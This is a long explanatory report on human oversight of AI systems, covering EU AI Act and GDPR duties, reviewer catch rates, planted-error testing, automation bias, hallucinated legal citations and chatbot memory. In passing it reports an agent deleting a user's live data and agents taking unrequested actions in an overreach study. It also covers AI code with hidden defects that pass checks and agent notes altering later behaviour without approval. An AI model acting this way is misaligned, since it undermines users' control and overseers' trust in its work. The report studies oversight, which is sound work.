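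The list of uses within those areas is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *Employment* page lists a tool that ranks job applicants as an example in scope. The Commission also gives the example of a system that scores people's eligibility for social housing or unemployment benefits.

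Ordinary chatbot use mostly falls outside the high-risk duties. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include drafting a letter, summarising a report or answering a customer's question about a parcel. Even in lending, the draft guidelines exclude systems used only for customer service from the credit-scoring category, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. But the duties depend on how a system is used, so "It is just a chatbot" isn't a legal analysis, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If the email firm set up its system to rank job applicants who wrote to its inbox, that use would probably be high-risk.

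Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the supplier presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

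Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category because, according to the European Commission's draft, human involvement can't change the system's purpose. It may help a supplier show that the system qualifies for an exemption, for example because it does only preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. A supplier also can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because under the draft, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose are assessed as a whole.

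The main oversight duty for suppliers is in *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online with the 2026 amendments. A supplier must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
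- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

The wording of Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so a firm could in principle put a person on the loop, monitoring the system and intervening when needed. That would be hard to justify for a system that rejects job applicants, because they might never learn that there was a decision to reverse.

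The Act requires human approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those fields include some of the most serious uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

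*Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people in an Annex III area, they must tell those people that it is being used.

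On paper, these rules give the overseer of a high-risk system the authority that Leiva says is often missing. They don't specify how many cases one person may review or how long each should take. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the person in the loop is or exactly how to comply. The first complaint is only partly fair, because Article 26 leaves the choice to the organisation and lists the qualities the person must have. An organisation chart does not prove that anyone has these qualities, though IAPP reports that many teams point to one and assume it is enough.

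The division of work between supplier and user may also leave a gap. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act splits responsibility for automation bias. The supplier has to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the user hires them, sets their targets and decides how many cases they see in a day. Article 26, which sets out the user's duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

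More detailed technical standards could answer some of these questions, but most do not exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026.

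| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A different duty already applies to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. The Omnibus did not postpone that date, according to the law firm COBALT. The duty seems to cover set-ups B and C, in which the system writes to customers directly, but whether it covers set-up A, in which an employee sends each reply, is less clear.

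### When a human decision still counts as automated

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Reviewing decisions on request after they are made requires far less work than approving every decision beforehand.

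If a rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, firms have a reason to add a person who has no influence on the decision. To prevent this, Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidance in 2018 that requires meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

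The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted as the automated decision, the applicant might have no way to get an explanation of the score. The bank usually could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

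The judgment narrows the loophole that Wilson and colleagues described. The earlier score can still count as the decision even if a bank employee signs every refusal. However, the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a reviewer who usually agrees with the system may have considered each case properly and found the system right. To show that its reviewers matter, a firm will need records of what they looked at and when they disagreed.

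Most refunds at the email firm are probably too small to affect anyone significantly in the sense of Article 22, although a customer might argue that refusing a refund owed under a contract has legal effects. The risk would be higher if the system closed customers' accounts or decided who could buy on credit.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act also allows organisations to automate a wider range of significant decisions than before, as long as they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such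 as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, sets out the reviewer's role in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and consider all the available data and any additional factors. They should also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An employee who skims 1,000 drafts at 30 seconds each would struggle to review them this way.

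### Whether the law should require approval of every action

Researchers and companies disagree about how much human control the law should demand of agents. Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors take a strict position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to a fully autonomous agent that writes and runs new code by itself. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, because the system acts on errors that a person could have caught. They conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

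In 1980, American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared the report with other warning systems and found that it was wrong. The incident supports human control, but that control worked because people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. If they could only have approved or rejected the computers' report, keeping them in the loop would have helped much less.

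In its February 2026 study of agents in use, Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It cites as evidence that experienced users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent. Anthropic wants rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. It also asks the makers of agent products to give users trustworthy information about what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it.

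The study supports the claim about friction better than the claim about safety, because it didn't compare how much harm occurred with and without approvals. Anthropic also sells agents, so it would benefit from looser rules. In law, medicine or finance, unlike in software, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and a person who only watches is less likely to notice an error in time.

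The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone can oppose fully autonomous agents without wanting a prompt before every search or file, and Anthropic does not object to approval as such. The disagreement is over whether the ability to intervene is enough. It often is when errors build up slowly and someone can reverse them, but it wasn't for Lemkin, who learned of the deletion only after it had happened, even though he was using the agent himself.

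Anthropic's own figures suggest a narrower rule than the one it opposes. It estimates that requiring approval only for irreversible actions would affect about eight actions in every 1,000. Exempting harmless ones, such as most emails, would lower that number further. Software can't always tell which actions are irreversible, so the rule would have to clearly list the actions that need approval, such as deleting live data, paying out more than a set amount, or publishing personal information. This would cause far less friction than requiring approval for everything, but its benefit would still depend on whether the person approving notices when something is wrong.

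## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A firm can measure how often its reviewers notice errors by calculating their catch rate, the share of errors they find among those they are shown.

### The arithmetic of review

Four numbers determine how many errors get past a review:

**errors that go out = N × e × (1 − r × d)**

N is the number of cases, e is the share that are wrong, r is the share that someone reviews before they take effect, and d is the catch rate. Suppose 4% of the email firm's 1,000 daily drafts, or 40, are wrong and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see.

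| Arrangement | Calculation | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 × 1 | 40 |
| Review a random 5% | 40 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.6) | 38.8 |
| Review everything | 40 × (1 − 0.6) | 16 |
| Review everything, catch rate of 80% | 40 × (1 − 0.8) | 8 |
| Review everything, half as many errors in the drafts | 20 × (1 − 0.6) | 8 |

Reviewing a random 5% prevents only about one error a day. The last two rows show that the firm could halve the remaining errors by improving either its reviewers' catch rate or the drafts.

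The formula assumes that the reviewed cases are typical. If staff instead review the riskiest 5% of emails, and those contain half of the errors, r should be 0.5, the share of errors under review. Then 40 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 28 errors get through. Reviewing all 1,000 emails in a hurry, with a catch rate of only 30%, would let the same number through. Careful review of the 50 riskiest emails can therefore catch as many errors as skimming all 1,000, in less than a third of the time.

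The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change 2% of the 960 good drafts, they add about 19 errors to the 16 they missed. The total is about 35, hardly better than the 40 the firm would have had with no review.

### Planting known errors

The firm can't calculate its catch rate from ordinary records, because the errors that reviewers miss don't appear in them. It can plant errors that it already knows about:

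1. Experienced staff select 50 drafts and confirm that they are correct.
2. They change one thing in each, such as the delivery date, the refund amount or a missing warning.
3. The software mixes five of these drafts a day into the normal queue for ten working days. Planting all 50 on one day would more than double the number of errors and might put reviewers on alert.
4. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software stops it before it reaches a customer.
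5. The firm divides the number found by the number planted.

If reviewers find 30 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. At those rates, between 11 and 22 of the 40 daily errors would get through a full review. Finding 120 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%. A test with 50 errors is therefore enough to tell a good review from a bad one, but it can't detect a small improvement.

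Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) examined this problem in a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, in which a model had written contradictions into the papers. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. A planted sentence that reads oddly in an email would inflate the catch rate in the same way.

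A firm testing its reviewers should also plant several kinds of error and report a separate catch rate for each. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial AI review tools. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a firm that plants only wrong dates still won't learn whether its staff would notice a missing safety warning.

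A second method uses real errors. Suppose two employees separately check the same 500 replies. One finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first employee found six of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If the first employee's 12 errors are 60% of the total, the estimated total is 12 / 0.6 = 20, of which the pair found 16. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, since those appear on neither list.

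### Why reviewers miss errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the control of industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand also lose the skill they need in an emergency.

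At the email firm, a better model could make this worse. If the error rate fell from 4% to 0.4%, an employee skimming drafts all day would come across an error about once every two hours. Fewer errors would go out, but the employee would have less practice at recognising them and less reason to expect them.

Automation bias, the over-reliance that the AI Act warns about, can lead a reviewer to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. Seeing the system's draft first makes this bias stronger. An employee who would have worked out that a customer is owed $40 may read a draft offering $25 and find it reasonable.

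Approval fatigue is the loss of attention in people who have to approve many actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that stops asking about an action because its user has approved it 20 times could therefore be acting without the user's real consent.

Generated text also lacks some of the usual signs of careless work. A model can state the wrong refund policy in clear, polite sentences, where a person who misunderstood the policy might write a confused reply. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers used similar shortcuts, such as assuming code was correct because it passed its tests.

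The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after the doctors had become used to having it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

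The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The AI also marked images rather than writing text. The study suggests that reviewers can lose skill within months, but it is weak evidence about how much skill someone would lose by approving emails.

Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects to make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on approvals from tired reviewers, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of review worse. Each step is plausible, but the loop as a whole is a hypothesis.

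### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination did better.

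| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI alone was more accurate than the person, adding the person usually made the results worse. One research group tested several tasks with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

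Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI, while people who are worse at it overrule correct answers. This could explain why some reviewers "correct" good drafts. If so, the email firm should choose reviewers who are better than the model at applying the refund policy, and an outsider hired to click through drafts could do harm.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, as in an approval step. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, which is a problem for firms that rely on explanations to make review effective. However, about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), although the interval included zero. Editing a draft may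 therefore work better than approving or rejecting one.

The experiments are out of date as a guide to how good AI is, since nearly all of them predate widespread use of generative models. What they found about how people respond to advice is likely to hold for longer, but the results varied enormously between experiments, and much of the variation remains unexplained.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an early experiment with a generative model, found a similar problem among professionals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those with access worked faster and produced better results. The researchers designed another task that the model would tend to get wrong, because it required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. On that task,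 consultants without AI were correct about 84% of the time, while those with it were correct 60–70% of the time. Current models might well solve it, but the result still matters because skilled people, doing the kind of work they do for a living, often failed to notice that the task was beyond the model.

Newer experiments test people who supervise agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or code with a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

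Those participants were actively checking, so a log of their clicks would have looked like diligent review. In the team's earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person recalled becoming more careful only after a model cited an article that didn't exist. The email firm can apply this by making hidden errors visible where possible. For example, software could compare every delivery date in a draft with the courier's record and display a warning if they differ.

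Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

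The group with rules did worst. Its 35 members faced 245 overreaching actions in total and 148 went ahead, so they blocked about 40%. That was 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action, which implies that group blocked roughly 60%. Participants with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them, and a person approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead.

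Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, since a user might be happy for an agent to do something extra, particularly in a simulation where the money isn't real. Yan also compared the three designs as complete packages, so the experiment doesn't identify what made the rules less effective. Even so, it is good evidence that users can approve an action nobody requested even when the approval prompt appears at the right moment.

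Catch rates can be low for human work too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted into a paper. A firm whose reviewers catch few errors in AI output should therefore test how well they check their colleagues' work before it blames automation.

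People also catch serious problems. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, a maintainer rejected an agent's harmful code. Together with the bird experiment and the visible defects in the programming study, this suggests that review works much better when the reviewer knows the subject and has evidence that can reveal the error.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says clicking through so many prompts leads to approval fatigue over time.

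The 93% acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the requests may be sound. Suppose 7% of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 70 and accept the other 930, for an acceptance rate of 93% and a catch rate of 100%. Someone who paid no attention and refused 7% of requests at random would also accept 93%, but would catch only about five of the 70 bad ones, a catch rate of 7%.

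To tell these reviewers apart, the firm would need to know how many requests were bad. Planted errors provide that information. A change in the acceptance rate over time can also be a useful warning, for instance if it rises through an afternoon while the mix of requests stays the same. The rate provides little information about people who have turned on automatic approval, since they rarely see a prompt.

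### Invented citations

Court filings provide a public record of errors that got past a person responsible for checking them. In 2023, a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a database of such incidents, which contained 2,334 entries by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

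Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out inventions that no one noticed. It also can't be used to calculate how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers corrected before submitting them.

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin's quarterly counts have since fallen:

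| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to late November | 117 |

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". In the formula, e has probably fallen. The counts don't show that lawyers have become better at checking, and the last figure may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

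One of the 2026 judgments concerned a lawyer in a trademark dispute whose brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that, by his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in the other side's fees and costs.

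An invented case is one of the easiest legal errors to catch, because a lookup tool can show that it doesn't exist. Hicks lists harder ones. Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument, and checking whether a later court overturned it requires a database that tracks such changes. A weak argument may be obvious only to a lawyer who knows the client. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, similarly warns that false quotations and claims are difficult to discover. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of errors overall even as invented cases become rarer, if most of the remaining errors are harder to catch.

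Specialised legal tools have had the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Those rates are for older products and are best read as historical figures.

In science, the trend has gone the other way. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers. It found suspected fakes in one paper in 435 in early 2026, up from about one in 1,600 in 2023, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), a Polish news report, adds that two experts checked a random sample of 400 suspicious references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. Some may come from human error, but all of them got past the authors and into published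 papers.

An analysis covered in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* found that newer models almost never invent references, but it hasn't been peer reviewed. If it is right, the growing number of fakes may come from wider use of AI, including older models, as Topaz explains. Total errors can rise even while the best models' error rate falls, if N in the formula grows faster than e shrinks.

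### Whether oversight rules legitimise faulty systems

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person can be blamed for a system they had little power to correct.

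Suppose a benefits office wants to use a system that gets 20% of its decisions wrong. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 80 wrong decisions a day would still reach claimants. The office might reject the system if it were fully automatic, but might accept it because "a person makes the final decision".

Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. A planted-error test could supply part of the evidence that the oversight works.

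One reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that overseers need the power to intervene, an understanding of the system and the situation, control over their own behaviour, and suitable intentions. Mitchell and colleagues also accept that a reviewer's presence doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, but they conclude that developers and employers should support reviewers properly. Their conclusion answers Green only if such support helps reviewers catch a larger share of errors in practice, which needs testing.

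Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be included in a decision for reasons other than correcting errors, such as treating people with dignity or making someone accountable. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear their case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for keeping people involved in some decisions, but an agency that relies on it shouldn't also claim that the person prevents mistakes.

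Mitchell and colleagues question the more optimistic view that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them while the task is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. Their first point is convincing, but testing the second requires studies that follow the same reviewers for months, because people in a short experiment have little time to adapt or lose skill.

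### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Mitchell and colleagues propose about 20 remedies for developers and employers and recommend using several together. Researchers have tested some of them, though often in settings very different from supervising agents.

**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** Reviewers record their own view first, or choose when to see the machine's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested versions of this with 199 people who received advice on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants using these designs relied on wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice with an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction might remove those designs. At the email firm, an employee could enter the refund they think is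 due before the draft appears.

**Planted errors.** Airports have long used software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to test screeners. Researchers have studied how reliably the results measure screeners' performance, which gives this method a longer record than most others. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Whether this improves the supervision of AI agents is still an open question.

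**Breaks and changes of task.** Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation. Participants noticed few of the automation's failures at first. After controlling the task by hand for ten minutes, they detected significantly more when the automation resumed. This supports having reviewers answer some emails without a draft, although a simulated engine display is much simpler to check than a written reply.

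Yan's experiment suggests a problem with requiring approval only for named actions when ordinary users write the rules and mostly choose "ask". It doesn't show that limits set in advance by an expert willing to choose "never" would fail.

**Automatic checks before human review.** Software checks whatever doesn't need judgement, and a person focuses on the rest. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, offers a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. The tool can't tell whether a real case supports the argument, and a reviewer who treats a clean result as proof could become less careful.

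**Monitoring the reviewers.** Software could track whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, or whether they disagree with the agent less as the day goes on. Mitchell and colleagues also propose two new measures: whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire. Both still need trials. Mitchell and colleagues concede that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. Staff might also learn to wait 20 seconds before clicking "approve", which would improve their recorded times without improving their reviews.

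Training can give reviewers practice in the underlying work and teach them which errors to expect and how to recognise when their attention is slipping. Employers can choose reviewers who have the right expertise and don't gain when an output is approved, and they can drop targets that reward speed. The case for these changes rests mostly on research into other kinds of automation and on arguments about incentives.

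The email firm could test several of these remedies without waiting for better research. It could randomly assign half of its reviewers to enter a refund amount before seeing the draft, plant the same 200 errors in both groups' queues, and compare the catch rates. If one group caught 120 and the other 150, the difference of 15 percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance, provided the errors were spread across enough reviewers. The firm should also count how many correct drafts each group changed, in case the group that caught more errors had just become more suspicious of every draft.

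## Checking whether a system learns while it is used

If a reviewer at the email firm corrects the same wrong refund period every morning, the system may or may not stop making the mistake, depending on where the correction goes. Most chatbots and agents don't write corrections into the model's weights during use, but their software may save them elsewhere and add them to the context later. A short test can help to tell whether the weights have changed or the software is reusing a saved correction.

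### What happens when someone types to a chatbot

Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compares a language model to a stateless function, a program that turns an input into an output and keeps nothing for next time. When an employee asks a chatbot about the refund period, four things happen:

1. The software assembles the context from its instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the new question.
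2. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.
3. The software adds that token to the context and repeats step 2 until the reply is complete.
4. When the employee writes again, the software sends the whole conversation back to the model with the new message at the end.

In symbols, where ~ means "is drawn from":

**next token ~ p(next token | context; weights)**

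Steps 3 and 4 make the context longer, but no step changes the weights. If the context includes a 14-day refund policy, the model might give "14" a probability of 0.97 at the point where the reply states the refund period. With a 45-day policy, it might give "45" a probability of 0.97 instead. Without any policy, it might spread the probability over common periods such as 14 and 30 days.

Because of step 4, the model reads the start of a conversation many times. Suppose the firm's instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each question and each answer takes 100. The model reads 1,100 tokens before its first answer and 2,900 before its tenth. Over the ten answers it reads 20,000 tokens in total, although the instructions and conversation together contain only 3,000. Providers can store some of the intermediate calculations to save time, but this doesn't change the weights either.

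Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying that the company kept its Claude 3 model in a single file and loaded it on tens of thousands of identical servers. Because the file never changed, one customer's chat couldn't alter the model that answered the next customer. Transformer's more recent article *Teaching AI to learn* also describes the weights of deployed frontier models as frozen.

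A chatbot's model normally stays the same until its developer replaces it with a new version, unlike the advertising models at Google and ByteDance, whose weights changed during use.

### Changes of context that look like learning

A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose an employee pastes in three old complaints marked "R2", "D1" and "R2", the firm's private codes for refund and delivery problems, followed by a fourth with no code. The model may well mark the fourth correctly. In a new chat without the examples, the model has no information about what "R2" means. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, was the first model to show this ability, according to Transformer.

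In retrieval, the software searches a store of documents for passages that match the question and adds the best ones to the model's context. Meta researchers introduced this method in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Web search works in much the same way, but the passages come from public web pages. If a courier company announces a strike this morning, a model trained last year can mention it this afternoon.

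Saved memories are facts about a user. Riemer and Peter (2025) explain in *AI doesn't really 'learn'* that the software stores these facts in a database outside the model and inserts them into the prompt, where the user doesn't see them.

Agents can also write notes for themselves. A skill file is a longer note with instructions for a kind of task, such as "for a late parcel, check the courier's record before opening the refund policy". The software adds it to the context when a similar task comes up. Gemini Spark, a Google agent, saves text files and code on a remote computer and can use them in later chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Users can delete these files in the agent's settings.

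| What looks like learning | What is stored, and where | Who can see or delete it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The examples, in the conversation | The user | For that chat, or until they no longer fit in the context |
| Retrieved documents | The documents, in the firm's own store | Staff who manage the store | Until someone changes or removes them |
| Web search | Pages on public websites, with extracts in the conversation | The website's owner controls the page; the user can delete the chat | The extracts last for the chat, and a later search may find something else |
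| Saved memories | Facts about a user, in the provider's database | The user, and sometimes an administrator | Usually until someone deletes them |
| An agent's notes and skill files | Text or code, in storage the agent can write to | Whoever controls the storage, and often the agent | Until a person or the agent changes or deletes them |

An agent's notes need the most attention from overseers because they can change how the system later acts without anyone's approval. If an agent saves a customer's false claim that refunds are available for 45 days, it may apply that rule to other customers. The email firm could prevent this by holding each new note until an employee has read it, as it does with refunds.

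### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Willison warned in 2024 that there was no point in telling a chatbot something to improve its answers in future conversations. Doing so still does not change the model's weights, but the main products now carry a lot of information from one chat to the next. The table is based on the companies' help pages from August to October 2026, including OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

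| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Saved memories and a summary drawn from past chats, files and connected apps | Separate topics, saved during chats | Insights drawn from past chats, and facts the user asks it to save |
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave things out | A list of every topic | Past chats and saved facts |
| Effect of deleting a chat | Any separate saved memory remains | Memories from that chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |
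| How long it lasts | Saved memories: until deleted, with logs kept for up to 30 more days | Until deleted, subject to the account's data retention policy | Chats: 18 months by default; saved facts: until deleted |
| How to ask without memory | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" | Pause memory and turn off searches of past chats | Turn off both Memory and saved facts |

ChatGPT's memory has changed the most. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the first version, from April 2024, wrote short notes during a conversation, usually because the user had asked it to. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats. The company began releasing a more capable version on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026). This version also revises memories as time passes, so they can change without the user typing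 anything. For example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went there.

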